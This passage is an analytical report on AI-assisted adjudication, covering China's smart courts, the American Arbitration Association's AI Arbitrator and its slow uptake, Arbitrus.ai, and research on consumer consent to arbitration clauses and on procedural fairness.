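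The 98% is even weaker evidence of acceptance, because some outcomes cannot be appealed. In China, a party cannot appeal a mediated settlement once both sides have signed it, and a case that the claimant withdraws leaves no judgment to appeal. Small-claims judgments cannot be appealed either, though the loser can apply for a retrial. In 2019, the small-claims procedure covered simple money claims of up to 30% of the average annual wage in the province, far more than the price of an $80 lamp. The limit has been 50% since 2022, and parties can now agree to use the procedure for claims of up to twice the average wage, giving up their right to appeal by consent.

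Suppose that, of 1,000 concluded cases, 600 end in mediation or withdrawal, 250 in small-claims judgments and 150 in ordinary judgments. If losers appeal in 20 cases, the court can report that 98% of its cases ended without an appeal, but the appeal rate among the 150 ordinary judgments, the only cases open to appeal, is about 13%. Calculating the real rate would require knowing the number of ordinary judgments and allowing for losers who think an appeal isn't worth the cost.

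Internet courts are hard to compare with ordinary courts because they took over most of the online disputes in their cities. An ordinary court in Hangzhou hears divorces, building disputes and other cases in which people have more reason to appeal. It would be better to compare small online disputes in Hangzhou with similar disputes in a city without an internet court, counting only judgments that the loser could appeal.

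Papagianneas notes that reversals and retrials count against lower courts in performance evaluations, so judges have a reason to encourage settlements that no higher court can reverse. Warnings about deviation may also steer them towards the result the appeal court would prefer. A fall in reversals might therefore mean that judgments have improved, or only that trial judges have become better at predicting what appeal courts will decide.

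### Consistency and control

Supporters of the smart courts argue that software makes justice more consistent as well as cheaper. If two buyers receive identical cracked lamps, it seems unfair for one to get $80 and the other $40 because they had different judges. Zhang Qin is a judge in Zhejiang province, where her court uses software to compare disputed textile patterns with more than 103,000 registered artworks. She told Xinhua that the objectivity of AI increases both parties' confidence in judgments. This is plausible, but it is her impression and isn't based on a survey of the people who lost.

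Judgments can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose that 70 of 100 judges would award a full refund for a cracked lamp and 30 would award half. If a third of the minority switch sides to avoid explaining themselves, the next 100 judgments split 80 to 20. If the software learns from those judgments and a third of the remaining minority switch, the split becomes about 87 to 13. The courts now look more certain, although nobody has re-examined the question. Ferrari and colleagues raise this concern about Faxin, since the decisions that AI influences later become its training data.

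Critics see control as the main purpose. Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn in *Automating Fairness?* that enthusiasm for algorithmic government and attacks on judges' authority could be intertwined. Fan (2025) argues in *被敞视的法官* (roughly, "The Judge Under Observation") that digital systems let superiors follow a judge's work continuously, which encourages a merely formal uniformity. Sprick is more worried about politically sensitive cases, in which a judge may be glad to share responsibility with a machine. The Supreme People's Court launched its Faxin language model in November 2024, and marketing material promises that it keeps to a "correct political orientation". This could matter a great deal to someone suing a city government, though it may make little difference to a dispute about a lamp.

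Papagianneas goes further than most critics by arguing that closer supervision is a deliberate goal of the reform. He thinks the courts can become more independent in ordinary cases while the Communist Party finds it easier to intervene in the few that matter to it. The official documents support his claim about the reform's aims, since the 2022 opinion lists supervision among the uses of AI. They are much weaker evidence of how often leaders intervene, or how often judges change their minds after a warning.

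His reading also suggests that a system that serves political ends elsewhere could still give a buyer and a seller a cheap and fair decision. Their satisfaction would be poor evidence that the system treats a dissident or a striking worker fairly. It would also be poor evidence that people accept a machine's authority, because the parties may not know what the machine did. According to *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026), "transparency" in the United States, Britain and Australia is supposed to help the parties challenge how a court uses AI, whereas in China it makes the process visible to supervisors. A court president may therefore be able to see that the judge in the lamp case received a warning and changed her draft, while the seller who lost sees only the final judgment.

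## The first AI arbitration services and their uptake

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit founded in 1926, opened a service called the AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. Software drafts the award, and the procedure can't start unless both parties agree to it. By contrast, a party to a Chinese lawsuit may never learn that a language model helped to write the judgment. Other arbitration bodies, including China's main international one, had issued guidelines on using AI, but Mayer Brown (2025) describes the AI Arbitrator as the first tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards. Because parties are free to refuse it, their choices should show whether people want a machine's draft, and hardly anyone chose it in the first few months.

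At launch, the service covered only two-party construction cases that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without witnesses, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). In May 2026 it took claims of up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The association has since extended it to commercial disputes, apparently after mid-May, when law firms still described it as open only to construction cases. The $25,000 limit may still apply, so suppose that the hotel builder claims for only 300 of its 500 lamps, or $24,000.

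### From filing to award

If the supplier refuses the AI procedure, the association refunds the builder's $2,500 filing fee and moves the case to the ordinary arbitration the contract provides for. If the supplier agrees, the builder has ten business days to upload its statement, evidence and legal authorities. The supplier then has ten to respond, and the builder ten more to reply. The software writes a description of each document, and the party can edit that description.

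Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, neither the software nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside the parties' submissions. A supplier that agrees to the procedure but files nothing can still lose, because the case goes ahead without it. Since January 2026, the platform has flagged missing submissions for the arbitrator.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster, and the rules give no criteria for the choice. If a party objects that the arbitrator is biased or not diligent, the AI picks another. The software therefore chooses the person who will check its work, which is a little odd. The association could remove any suspicion by drawing names at random.

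Next, the software summarises the claims, each side's position and the key issues, and builds a timeline. Both sides comment on these summaries, and the arbitrator reads the comments. If the timeline shows the lamps arriving on 3 March but the supplier has a receipt dated 5 March, the supplier can point this out. The parties can catch misreadings of the file at this step, but not bad legal reasoning, because the software has not yet produced any legal reasoning.

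The parties see nothing more until the final award. The software prepares summaries of the key issues for the arbitrator to edit. It then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis. Next, the software drafts an award with brief reasons for the arbitrator to review. The signed award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Afterwards the arbitrator can correct typing or calculation errors but cannot revisit the decision.

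A supplier who loses therefore cannot tell whether the arbitrator changed the outcome in the AI's draft, and would struggle to find out later. Parties who use the rules agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in court. They can ask for copies of case documents, but the association decides which ones are confidential. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would be interested to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case.

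There is a reasonable argument for keeping individual drafts secret. A supplier who saw a draft in its favour and then lost would probably use it to attack the award, and an arbitrator who expected that might hesitate to change the draft. But this doesn't justify withholding the override rate, because a rate calculated over many cases would reveal nothing about any one of them.

The $2,500 fee has to cover both the association's charges and the arbitrator's pay, so it gives a rough idea of how much review the parties are buying. If the association kept $1,000 and the arbitrator charged $400 an hour, the rest would buy less than four hours. That might be plenty for a file with 20 invoices and some photographs, but it would be tight if the arbitrator had to work out independently what a long construction contract required.

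Review also depends on the software showing the arbitrator the right material. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026 list several faults that had just been fixed. Arbitrators could move on to the award amounts before giving the required feedback on the key issues, and the software could use its analysis of an issue in determining the award before that analysis was complete. Four known faults remained. One caused duplicate emails. The other three could leave out the analysis of key issues, leave out the case summary, or wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position statement. The association asked anyone who encountered one of these three to contact it so it could confirm that the arbitrator had all the relevant information. The notes do not link any of these faults to a real award, and most new software has similar faults. But they show that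 what human review of a draft involves can change from one release to the next.

### The wording of consent

The association built the system with the consulting firm McKinsey, using more than 1,500 of its own past construction awards, and refined the results with expert-labelled examples. Arbitrators and construction lawyers helped from the beginning, although McKinsey acknowledges some of them doubted an AI tool would be efficient.

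Past awards are a sensible source if the aim is to decide cases as the association's arbitrators would, but they do not show whether those arbitrators were right. If the arbitrators had tended to trust contractors' paperwork over homeowners' recollections, software that imitated them well would do the same. This could matter because the platform now asks whether either party is a homeowner, so some users may be families in dispute with a builder who has been through arbitration many times.

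The American Arbitration Association has changed how it describes the human arbitrator's role. Under its November 2025 rules, the parties consented to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, with the arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" it. The February 2026 version adds "revising as needed". The arbitrator could already rewrite any part of the draft under the first version, so the amendment mainly changed the description of the role. It may still help a party who reads only the consent clause, since "validating" suggests that the arbitrator just approves a decision already made.

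Descriptions of the system vary more elsewhere. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published before launch, calls the draft a "recommended award". In the association's interview *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, Zach Abramowitz suggested that the parties were choosing to have their dispute "essentially resolved by AI". Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive at the time, answered yes, and then explained where people step in. These descriptions can be reconciled, because the software proposes a result and a person is free to reject it. But the parties would learn more from knowing how often the person rejects the proposed result than from any of these labels.

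The rules let the parties agree at the start to a non-binding award, which is only advice. Until the July release, however, the platform's filing form selected a binding award by default, even though this is the most important term of the agreement. Claimants now have to choose one or the other.

So far the association has relied on consent given after a dispute arises, but companies could seek it earlier by writing the AI procedure into their standard terms. The National Law Review article already advises lawyers to consider whether new contracts should address AI-assisted arbitration expressly. It is unclear whether a customer who accepted such terms could still decline the procedure once a dispute arose. The rules do not specify when parties must agree to it, and they let a respondent decline, with no exception for one who agreed in advance. If the association enforced the contract, the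 customer would lose the right to decline that makes the present arrangement a good test of consent.

### Savings announced before any award

The association's main selling point is that the procedure is faster and cheaper. It published figures for both before the service opened.

| Date | Claimed effect | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, before launch | 20–25% faster, at least 35% cheaper | "Early testing" |
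| February 2026 | An award in 30–45 days instead of 60–75 | The association's projection, according to Akin Gump |
| Current page | 20–25% faster, 35–45% cheaper | "Early results" |

The first row comes from the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The time saving it advertises, 20 to 25%, is smaller than the one the association projected, which Akin Gump reported in February. Under that projection, cases that take 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45, a cut of 40 to 50%. A saving of 20 to 25% would bring them down only to between 45 and 60 days. The two claims may rest on different measurements, but the association has not explained the gap.

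Its current page attributes the 20–25% to "early results from the AI Arbitrator", which sounds like evidence from real cases. But the figure probably comes from the tests before launch, which produced exactly the same range.

The projection looks optimistic given the procedure's deadlines. The supplier has ten business days to agree, the two sides then have 30 for the builder's submission, the supplier's response and the builder's reply, and the arbitrator has five after that. The total is 45 business days, or about 63 calendar days, which is within the normal range for an ordinary case. This excludes public holidays, extensions and the time for commenting on the summaries. A counterclaim can add two more weeks.

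Faster drafting can't do much about this, because 40 of the 45 business days are allotted to the parties. Even if the arbitrator signed the award as soon as the parties finished, 56 calendar days would have passed. To get an award in 30 days, the builder and the supplier would have to file well before their deadlines. The July release helps, since finishing one stage early now brings the later deadlines forward. But a supplier that would rather keep its $24,000 for another month has no reason to file early.

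The claim about cost is harder to check because the association does not say which costs it counted. If it counted only the $2,500 fee, a saving of 35% implies that an ordinary case costs about $3,850, and a saving of 45% implies about $4,550. The builder would save between $1,350 and $2,050. If the builder also spends $5,000 on a lawyer under either procedure, the smaller saving reduces its total bill from $8,850 to $7,500, or by about 15%. The saving would be larger if the lawyer needed less time, which might happen if, for example, there is less to organise.

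The tests could still be right, since an arbitrator who starts with a good draft may well finish sooner. But the association's own arbitrators and lawyers ran them, so they left out the delays that opponents cause on purpose. Only completed cases between real opponents can show how much time the procedure saves the parties.

### One case and no award

In February 2026, three months after its launch, the service reportedly had one case on its docket. By March it had not issued an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

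The missing award is less informative than the fact that there was only one case. If every deadline was used in full, a case filed on the opening day would have ended in about the middle of January, but one filed in February would not have been due until April. The one pending case could easily have produced no award by March even if everything was running normally. The low number of cases is more informative because many parties already used the association for arbitration. It has handled more than eight million cases since 1926, an average of about 80,000 a year. However, most of those parties' disputes would have been too large for the service, involved witnesses or had nothing to do with construction.

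The uptake rate depends on how many small construction disputes were eligible in those three months. It was 5% if there were 20 and 0.05% if there were 2,000. The association's page for the service lists five industry prizes and a nomination for a sixth, but doesn't give the number of cases, arbitral awards or changed drafts.

The association should be able to learn much more than this from its accounts, because every claimant who proposes the procedure pays $2,500 and gets it back if the respondent refuses. If 50 claimants paid and 49 received refunds, claimants were fairly keen and respondents stopped nearly every case. If only one claimant paid, respondents hardly had a chance to refuse. The docket would show one case either way, but the two situations call for opposite remedies.

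### Why parties held back

Quinn Emanuel says there has been no award partly because both sides must agree to the procedure. This is surely part of the explanation, but it would explain more if many claimants had proposed the procedure. They risk little by proposing it, because if the other side refuses, they lose ten business days but no money.

Claimants seldom make the decision alone, though, and the lawyers who advise them have their own reasons to wait. If the builder loses one of the first AI cases, it may blame the lawyer who suggested AI arbitration, whereas the lawyer can blame a loss in ordinary arbitration on the evidence or the arbitrator. *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece on the American Arbitration Association's website, describes a common reaction among arbitration specialists, which is that AI will never be able to resolve disputes. The piece rejects that view and presents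 the service as a worthwhile experiment. It also mentions the suspicion that arbitrators will simply rubber-stamp the AI's drafts, but its response, to "prefer not to be cynical", is unlikely to reassure a lawyer with a client to protect.

Some clients may be more enthusiastic than their lawyers. One insurer's general counsel said she would send any case under $50,000 to an AI arbitrator "in a heartbeat", according to Legal Tech Monitor's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2025). Her remark is consistent with the empty docket because the service did not accept insurance disputes. She was also speaking only for the insurer's side. An insurer with many small cases can accept one bad result if it saves money on the rest, but an opponent with a single claim cannot. The same article lists reasons for insurers to hesitate, including algorithmic bias and the risk of being sued for handling a claim in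 bad faith, and treats consent as the biggest concern.

Doubt about enforcement could discourage even parties who trust the software. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, an award that a human signs is more likely to be enforced than a machine's own decision. But as of May 2026 no court had ruled on an award from an AI-assisted process, according to the National Law Review article. Suppose the builder expects to win, puts the chance of a court challenge at 20%, and would pay $10,000 to defend the award. Its expected cost is $2,000, more than the $1,350 it might save in fees. The first winner to defend an award in court would also be paying for a precedent that every later user gets free. Each party therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to go first, which could keep all of them from using the service.

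Unfamiliarity may be a simpler explanation, and a more hopeful one for the American Arbitration Association. Its survey with Jus Mundi, a legal research company, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. The title of the association's announcement, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), implies that using AI increases trust, but distrust could also be the reason some people don't use it. A lawyer can also trust AI to summarise emails without wanting it to draft the award in her client's case.

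Later case counts could help separate these explanations. If unfamiliarity was the main obstacle, cases should increase as lawyers get used to AI, even if the rules stay the same. If lawyers feared annulment, cases should jump after a court confirms the first contested award. If respondents' vetoes were the problem, neither change would add many cases. The extension to commercial disputes complicates the comparison, because a larger pool of eligible disputes could itself produce more cases.

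So far, the slow start is weak evidence that people reject machine decisions. The parties were refusing, or not considering, a new procedure for small construction disputes, and no court had tested its awards. Many of them might have been just as slow to try a human arbitrator with no record. But the slow start does count against the idea that demand for AI judging already exists and a respected provider only has to offer the service.

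### A simulator that needs only one party

In March 2026 the association announced a second product, the Resolution Simulator, which one side in a construction dispute can use without the other's consent. That side uploads its own submissions, and the system produces a simulated decision that is confidential and not binding. A builder might use it to find weak points in its case before filing, or to decide whether to accept an offer of $15,000.

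The association had said in January that it was exploring ways to help parties evaluate their cases early, so it may not have designed the simulator in response to low uptake. The product suits a market in which lawyers are curious about the software but don't want to be bound by it. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* of June 2026 warns against confusing the simulator, which only helps one party to plan, with the arbitration, which resolves a dispute.

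The warning also applies to any usage figures. If 1,000 lawyers ran simulations, that would show that they found a cheap second opinion useful, but not that any of them would accept it as an award. The simulations are also based on one side's documents. The builder's file may contain 40 photographs of cracked lamps and leave out the email in which its site manager admitted dropping a pallet.

The simulator might even make parties more reluctant to arbitrate with the AI. If builders try the simulator first and propose the AI procedure only when the simulated decision favours them, a supplier who receives a proposal could reasonably suspect that the builder has already had a good result from similar software, and refuse. The suspicion would be weaker if suppliers routinely ran their own simulations. Both sides might then agree when each had received a favourable answer, but the actual decision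 would be worse than at least one of them expected.

The simulator could also help uptake by letting lawyers test it without risking a client's money. A lawyer could run ten closed cases through it and compare its decisions with the real awards. If they usually agreed, she would have some evidence of its reliability, which is a better basis for consent than marketing material. She would need to enter each side's documents fairly and remember that no human has reviewed the simulated decisions.

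### Arbitrus.ai and awards without a human

Fortuna Arbitration, whose founders' arguments for private machine judging were discussed earlier, went further than the association. It announced that its service, Arbitrus.ai, would start issuing binding decisions in February 2025. The software would run the whole arbitration and make the award without human sign-off.

The company set a flat price of $10,000 for Arbitrus.ai and compared it with $100,000 for arbitration before a human. That 90% saving is measured against a much more expensive kind of case than the association's 35%. For the builder's $24,000 claim, Arbitrus.ai would cost about 42% of the amount in dispute, while the association's procedure would cost about 10% and include a human arbitrator. The offer becomes attractive in a $1 million dispute, where $10,000 is only 1% of the amount, but parties with that much at stake also have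 more reason to worry about whether a court will enforce the result.

The founders' published evidence of quality comes from tests on 100 hypothetical disputes. Those tests can show something about the software's reasoning, but nobody in them had to pay. If, as the National Law Review article reports, no court had evaluated an AI-assisted award by May 2026, there could not have been many confirmed awards by then. Losers might have paid voluntarily without court action, which would be good evidence of acceptance if the company could document it.

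The association's slow start suggests that a machine-only service would struggle to attract cases if it relied on parties consenting after a dispute arose. Arbitrus.ai is less well known, has no human to reassure hesitant parties, and issues awards that face more legal doubt. It could still acquire cases through advance consent. Two companies might name it in a supply contract when neither expects a dispute. If the goods then arrive damaged, the supplier can't decline to take part, as it could under the association's procedure, and would have to argue in court that the clause is unenforceable. The service's caseload could therefore grow quickly even if businesses become no more willing to choose a machine once they know what the dispute is about.

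## Studies of how people agree to arbitration

According to Bloomberg Government, the American Arbitration Association expects its AI Arbitrator to eventually expand into consumer and employment law, where advance consent is common. No published study appears to have tested how customers or employees respond to a clause that names an AI arbitrator. But researchers have long studied clauses that name human arbitrators, and an AI clause would appear in the same contracts.

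### What people take from a clause they have just seen

Sovern, Greenberg and colleagues (2015), in *"Whimsy Little Contracts" with Unexpected Consequences*, showed 668 American adults a real seven-page credit card contract and asked them to give it as much attention as they would if it came with a new card. Its arbitration clause was in bold, with italics and capitals where it took away the right to sue in court, appeal, or join a class action (one lawsuit on behalf of many people).

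Of the respondents, 43% noticed that the contract required arbitration, and 61% of those thought they could still take a large dispute to court. Fewer than 9% understood both that the contract required arbitration and that it kept them from taking such a dispute to court. Of the 663 people who answered all eight factual questions, two got all eight right and 117 got none right. On average, respondents spent a little over four minutes on the contract, long enough to read about 14% of it.

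Failure to read explains only part of the misunderstanding. Even when a question stated that the arbitrator's decision was final, more people believed it was not final than believed it was. Many seemed to think that a form contract could not take away their right to go to court. Simpler wording might therefore help only a little. In an earlier experiment that Sovern and colleagues describe, shoppers answered 56% of questions correctly after seeing a short, simple contract, compared with 45% after a longer one.

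A trial lawyers' association, whose members bring the class actions that these clauses block, helped pay for the survey. However, the study may overstate how well informed people are, because the researchers excluded 928 people who could not say what kind of document they had just seen. Some of them may have skipped reading it, as they would at home.

Sommers (2024), in *What do consumers understand about predispute arbitration agreements?*, got similar results from about 1,000 adults who saw a bank's 28-page account agreement. They spent an average of 37 seconds on it, excluding extreme values. Only 16% knew that they could not take a large dispute to court against the bank's wishes, while 56% thought they could. Just 7% knew that they could not appeal a mistaken decision to another arbitrator. That misunderstanding would matter a great deal with an AI arbitrator, because a customer might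 accept the risk of a machine's mistakes in the belief that somebody can correct them.

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) tested what people would accept without reading. It invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% accepted them. In a later experiment with the same network, 83% accepted terms that asked for a kidney or another "redundant organ". Some students may have noticed these clauses and assumed, correctly, that no court would enforce them. Even so, the result is a strong reason to discount a high acceptance rate for an AI clause.

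People may pay even less attention to terms outside experiments. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a large study of internet users in which only 0.2% clicked through to the terms.

### Opting out and bringing a claim

The most detailed evidence on what happens after people agree to arbitration comes from the *Arbitration Study* (2015) by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Researchers examined about 850 contracts and 1,847 arbitration cases, and telephoned 1,007 credit card holders. Fewer than 16% of card issuers used arbitration clauses, but these issuers included many of the largest, so the clauses covered just over half of all card debt and as many as 80 million people. Clauses covered more than 99.9% of subscribers to the eight mobile phone companies in the study.

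When the interviewers asked people what had influenced their choice of card, nobody mentioned how the bank resolved disputes. When the interviewers suggested it as a factor, 31% said it had mattered, though some may just have been agreeing with the question. Customers who dislike arbitration can in principle choose another company, but on this evidence a bank that replaced its human arbitrators with software would probably lose few customers over it.

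About 27% of the card clauses let customers keep the right to sue if they opted out in time. The customer usually had to mail a signed letter within 30 or 60 days, and one large payday lender required certified mail within seven days. Sommers reports that only 0.3% of the people in the CFPB's survey believed they had been offered an opt-out, and none had used one. The bank agreement in her study allowed customers to opt out by telephone within 60 days. Only 18% of participants knew they could opt out, and only three people remembered the deadline. Such deadlines often pass before anything has gone wrong, so customers have to opt out before they have a reason to think about arbitration.

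Very few people use the arbitration they have agreed to. Across six kinds of financial product, consumers acting alone filed an average of 411 cases a year with the American Arbitration Association, which handled the vast majority of such disputes. This was about one case for every 195,000 people, counting just those covered by credit card clauses. Only about 25 disputes a year involved consumer claims of $1,000 or less.

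People rarely sue either, so arbitration isn't the only reason for these low numbers. The CFPB asked cardholders what they would do if their bank refused to remove a fee they knew was wrong. More than half said they would cancel the card, and only about 2% mentioned a lawyer or legal proceedings.

The clauses did more to stop class actions than to send individuals to an arbitrator. In 140 individual lawsuits against card issuers known to have a clause, the issuer asked for arbitration in only eight. In 40 class actions against such issuers, it did so about two-thirds of the time. Similarly, nearly every customer could agree to an AI clause while hardly any have a dispute decided by the AI.

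Lawyers have since begun filing large numbers of individual claims to push a company towards settlement, a tactic known as "mass arbitration" (Horton 2025). The company must pay most of each filing fee, which may be a couple of thousand dollars, according to the National Law Review. At $2,000 each, 1,000 claims would cost it $2 million before an arbitrator decided anything. If an AI provider charged $100 a case, the bill would fall to $100,000. Customers with good claims might then get a decision instead of waiting for a settlement, but they would lose much of their bargaining power. Companies facing mass arbitration therefore have a strong reason to want AI clauses, even if their customers don't want them.

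### The case for arbitration

Defenders of arbitration argue that customers can be treated well under terms they do not understand. One response is in the title of industry lawyers' reply to Sommers and Sovern, *If consumers are clueless about arbitration it's not industry's fault* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2023). People also ignore most other contract terms, and courts enforce those. But a customer who does not know what she agreed to has given weak consent, no matter whose fault it is.

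Hong (2016), testifying for the Consumer Bankers Association, complained that the CFPB had not addressed several of the association's comments, including some on the telephone survey. The survey's response rate was only 24%. But online surveys by Sommers and by Sovern and colleagues, which used different contracts, also found that few people understood they had given up the right to sue.

A stronger defence is that the clauses restrict customers less than critics say. Mondaq's *The Other Shoe Has Dropped* points out that the CFPB's findings contradicted several common criticisms. Most clauses did not limit damages, for example, and in most of the markets studied, nearly all customers with a clause could still use small claims court. For the buyer of an $80 lamp, that exception could be more useful than an opt-out, because she can use it after the shade arrives cracked. If an AI clause contained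 the same exception, she could still go to a human judge. Few people use small claims court, though. In areas with about 85 million residents, consumers filed fewer than 870 small claims against the major card issuers in 2012.

The CFPB's figures on speed and cost are fairly favourable to arbitration. Arbitrations that ended in a decision on the merits or a recorded settlement generally took no more than five months. Consumers' median initial fee was $125, and they travelled about 15 miles on average to hearings held in person. Arbitration was not clearly faster than individual federal lawsuits, which closed in a median of 127 days, or about four months, but most of those lawsuits apparently settled, and an arbitrator's decision may take longer than a settlement. Class actions took much longer, with an average of 690 days to final approval of a settlement.

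Win rates are harder to interpret, because a high rate for companies is compatible with either a fair forum or a biased one. Companies obtained relief in 227 of the 244 cases in which an arbitrator resolved their claims and the outcome was clear, or 93%. The rate is still 91% without the 60 cases in which the consumer did not take part. Consumers won something on their own claims in 32 cases and had debts reduced in 46, with five cases in both groups. But many of the companies' claims were for unpaid debts, which consumers may well have owed. Companies can also settle the consumers' claims they expect to lose, so arbitrators see mostly the weaker ones.

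Industry-funded surveys found that solid majorities of people who had been through arbitration were satisfied with it. But Sovern and colleagues note that most of those people had entered arbitration voluntarily. The surveys are better evidence for offering people arbitration than for requiring it in advance.

The CFPB later issued a rule on arbitration agreements, but Congress cancelled it in 2017, according to the CFPB. Companies that want to add AI to these clauses can therefore still use them.

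### Who knows the arbitrators

Companies that often go to arbitration can learn which arbitrators suit them, which gives them an advantage over customers, most of whom have only one case. Disputes between investors and brokerage firms are unusually good for measuring this advantage. Nearly all American brokerage contracts require arbitration, and the industry's regulator, FINRA, runs it. FINRA draws a random list of arbitrators, each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the remaining arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case.

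Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was after allowing for differences in the allegations, the financial product, the adviser's record and other features of the case. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

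The economists then looked at 536 cases for which they had the full random lists. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides had been equally well informed, leaning towards the industry should not have helped an arbitrator get chosen.

Suppose a list has five arbitrators who would award 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of a claim, and each side strikes two. If both sides know these figures, the firm strikes the two most generous, the customer strikes the two least generous, and the 50% arbitrator remains. If only the firm knows them, and the customer strikes two of the remaining three at random, the average award falls to 40% of the claim, a fifth less, even though both sides had the same number of strikes.

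Brokerages prepare for choosing arbitrators by tracking past decisions and keeping "strike lists" of arbitrators to avoid, according to Seru (2023). Customers with lawyers who specialised in these cases got arbitrators whose awards were about eight percentage points higher than those of arbitrators chosen when customers represented themselves. When FINRA limited each side to four strikes per list in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half. Both findings support the view that the firms' advantage comes from knowing the arbitrators.

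All arbitrators may also lean towards the side that keeps records, because they are paid only for cases they are chosen to hear. In the example, if every arbitrator cuts awards by five points to avoid being struck, even a perfectly informed customer gets 45%. Using a model, Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by about $60,000, with 40% of the gain coming from arbitrators no longer competing to be chosen. That figure is less certain than the selection results, because it depends on assumptions about what arbitrators would award if they did not need to be chosen.

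These results suggest a benefit of letting software pick the human arbitrator, as the American Arbitration Association's AI procedure does: an experienced company can't strike the arbitrators it fears. But the company could regain its advantage if it chooses the AI provider when it writes the contract.

### The National Arbitration Forum

The National Arbitration Forum was once the largest American arbitrator of overdue credit card debts. In July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it for presenting itself as neutral while hiding extensive ties to the debt collection industry. According to ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties*, the suit alleged that the Forum encouraged card issuers to name it in their contracts, and that hedge funds with ties to a large debt collection business owned part of the Forum through an entity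 created to hide the connection.

The Forum denied the allegations but settled within days. It agreed to stop administering consumer and employment arbitrations from 24 July, ten days after the suit was filed, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009). Because the Forum settled before trial, the case does not prove that its arbitrators favoured lenders.

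In its defence, the Forum said that lenders won 93.8% of debt collection cases in arbitration and more than 96% in court (quoted in Claims Journal's *Minnesota AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Firm*, 2009). Customers do often lose in court too, but overall win rates are a weak test for bias. If the customer plainly owes the money in 90 of every 100 cases, and the lender would win those anywhere, bias could affect only the other ten and would barely change the overall rate. Lenders may also have sent different kinds of cases to arbitration and to court, in which case the two rates are not comparable.

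Each cardholder had formally agreed to the Forum by accepting a contract that named it. But even one who read every word would not have learned about the alleged ownership ties. Better drafting could not have solved that problem, because investigating the ties required the power to demand records.

Companies still choose which provider to name in their contracts. Richard Frankel, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in a forthcoming article listed on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog that providers' responses to mass arbitration show that they have incentives to favour businesses. With AI arbitration, a company would also have reason to prefer a provider whose model tends to decide in the company's favour.

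### If the clause named an AI

Informed consent to an AI arbitration clause would require customers to know more than informed consent to an ordinary one. Fewer than 5% of the people in Sommers's survey could recall that the contract they had just seen mentioned arbitration, so most probably did not notice what kind of arbitrator it named. Evans would require specific agreement to an AI decider, but customers might give a second tick box at sign-up no more attention than the first.

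Suppose a marketplace with one million customers adds AI arbitration to its terms and nobody opts out. The marketplace could truthfully report that every customer had agreed. If customers understood the terms as well as the people in Sommers's survey, only about 160,000 would know that they could no longer insist on going to court. If they brought claims as rarely as the CFPB's figures suggest, about five claims a year would reach the AI.

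People who consent after a dispute arises are likely to be better informed. By then, the lamp buyer knows what she could lose and what evidence she has, and she has a reason to read about the procedure. In a 2012 survey that Sovern and colleagues cite, 68% of 603 bank customers said they should be able to choose between arbitration and court. But the company must also agree, and nobody seems to have measured how often consumers and companies agree to arbitrate at this stage. The closest evidence is discouraging. Few complaints on the European Commission's voluntary website reached a dispute body, and hardly anyone initially chose the American Arbitration Association's AI procedure.

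To find out whether its customers accept AI arbitration, a company could leave it out of the standard terms and offer it whenever someone makes a claim, with small claims court as the alternative. Fewer cases would probably go to the AI, but customers who chose it would at least have had a reason to compare it with a judge.

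## Experiments and surveys on accepting a machine's decision

To study how people react to a machine's decision, researchers describe a decision to them, vary who or what made it, and ask how fair it was. This measures the reaction more directly than customers' acceptance of arbitration clauses, since clicking past a clause doesn't show how someone would react to losing before a machine. Most of these experiments take their ideas from decades of research on human courts.

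### Why people accept losing to a human judge

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged mock disputes under different procedures. Winners and losers alike thought a procedure was fairer when the two sides controlled the presentation of evidence than when the decision-maker investigated. For *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts acted fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws.

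Psychologists disagree about why a chance to speak matters so much. Thibaut and Walker thought people value it because they expect a better result if they can present their evidence. Others think being listened to matters because it is a sign of respect. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on a work target before the experimenter fixed it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, and those who could not comment thought it was the least fair. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right.

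Accurate software could satisfy people who want to speak in order to improve the decision, but those who want respect from someone in authority may doubt that software can give it.

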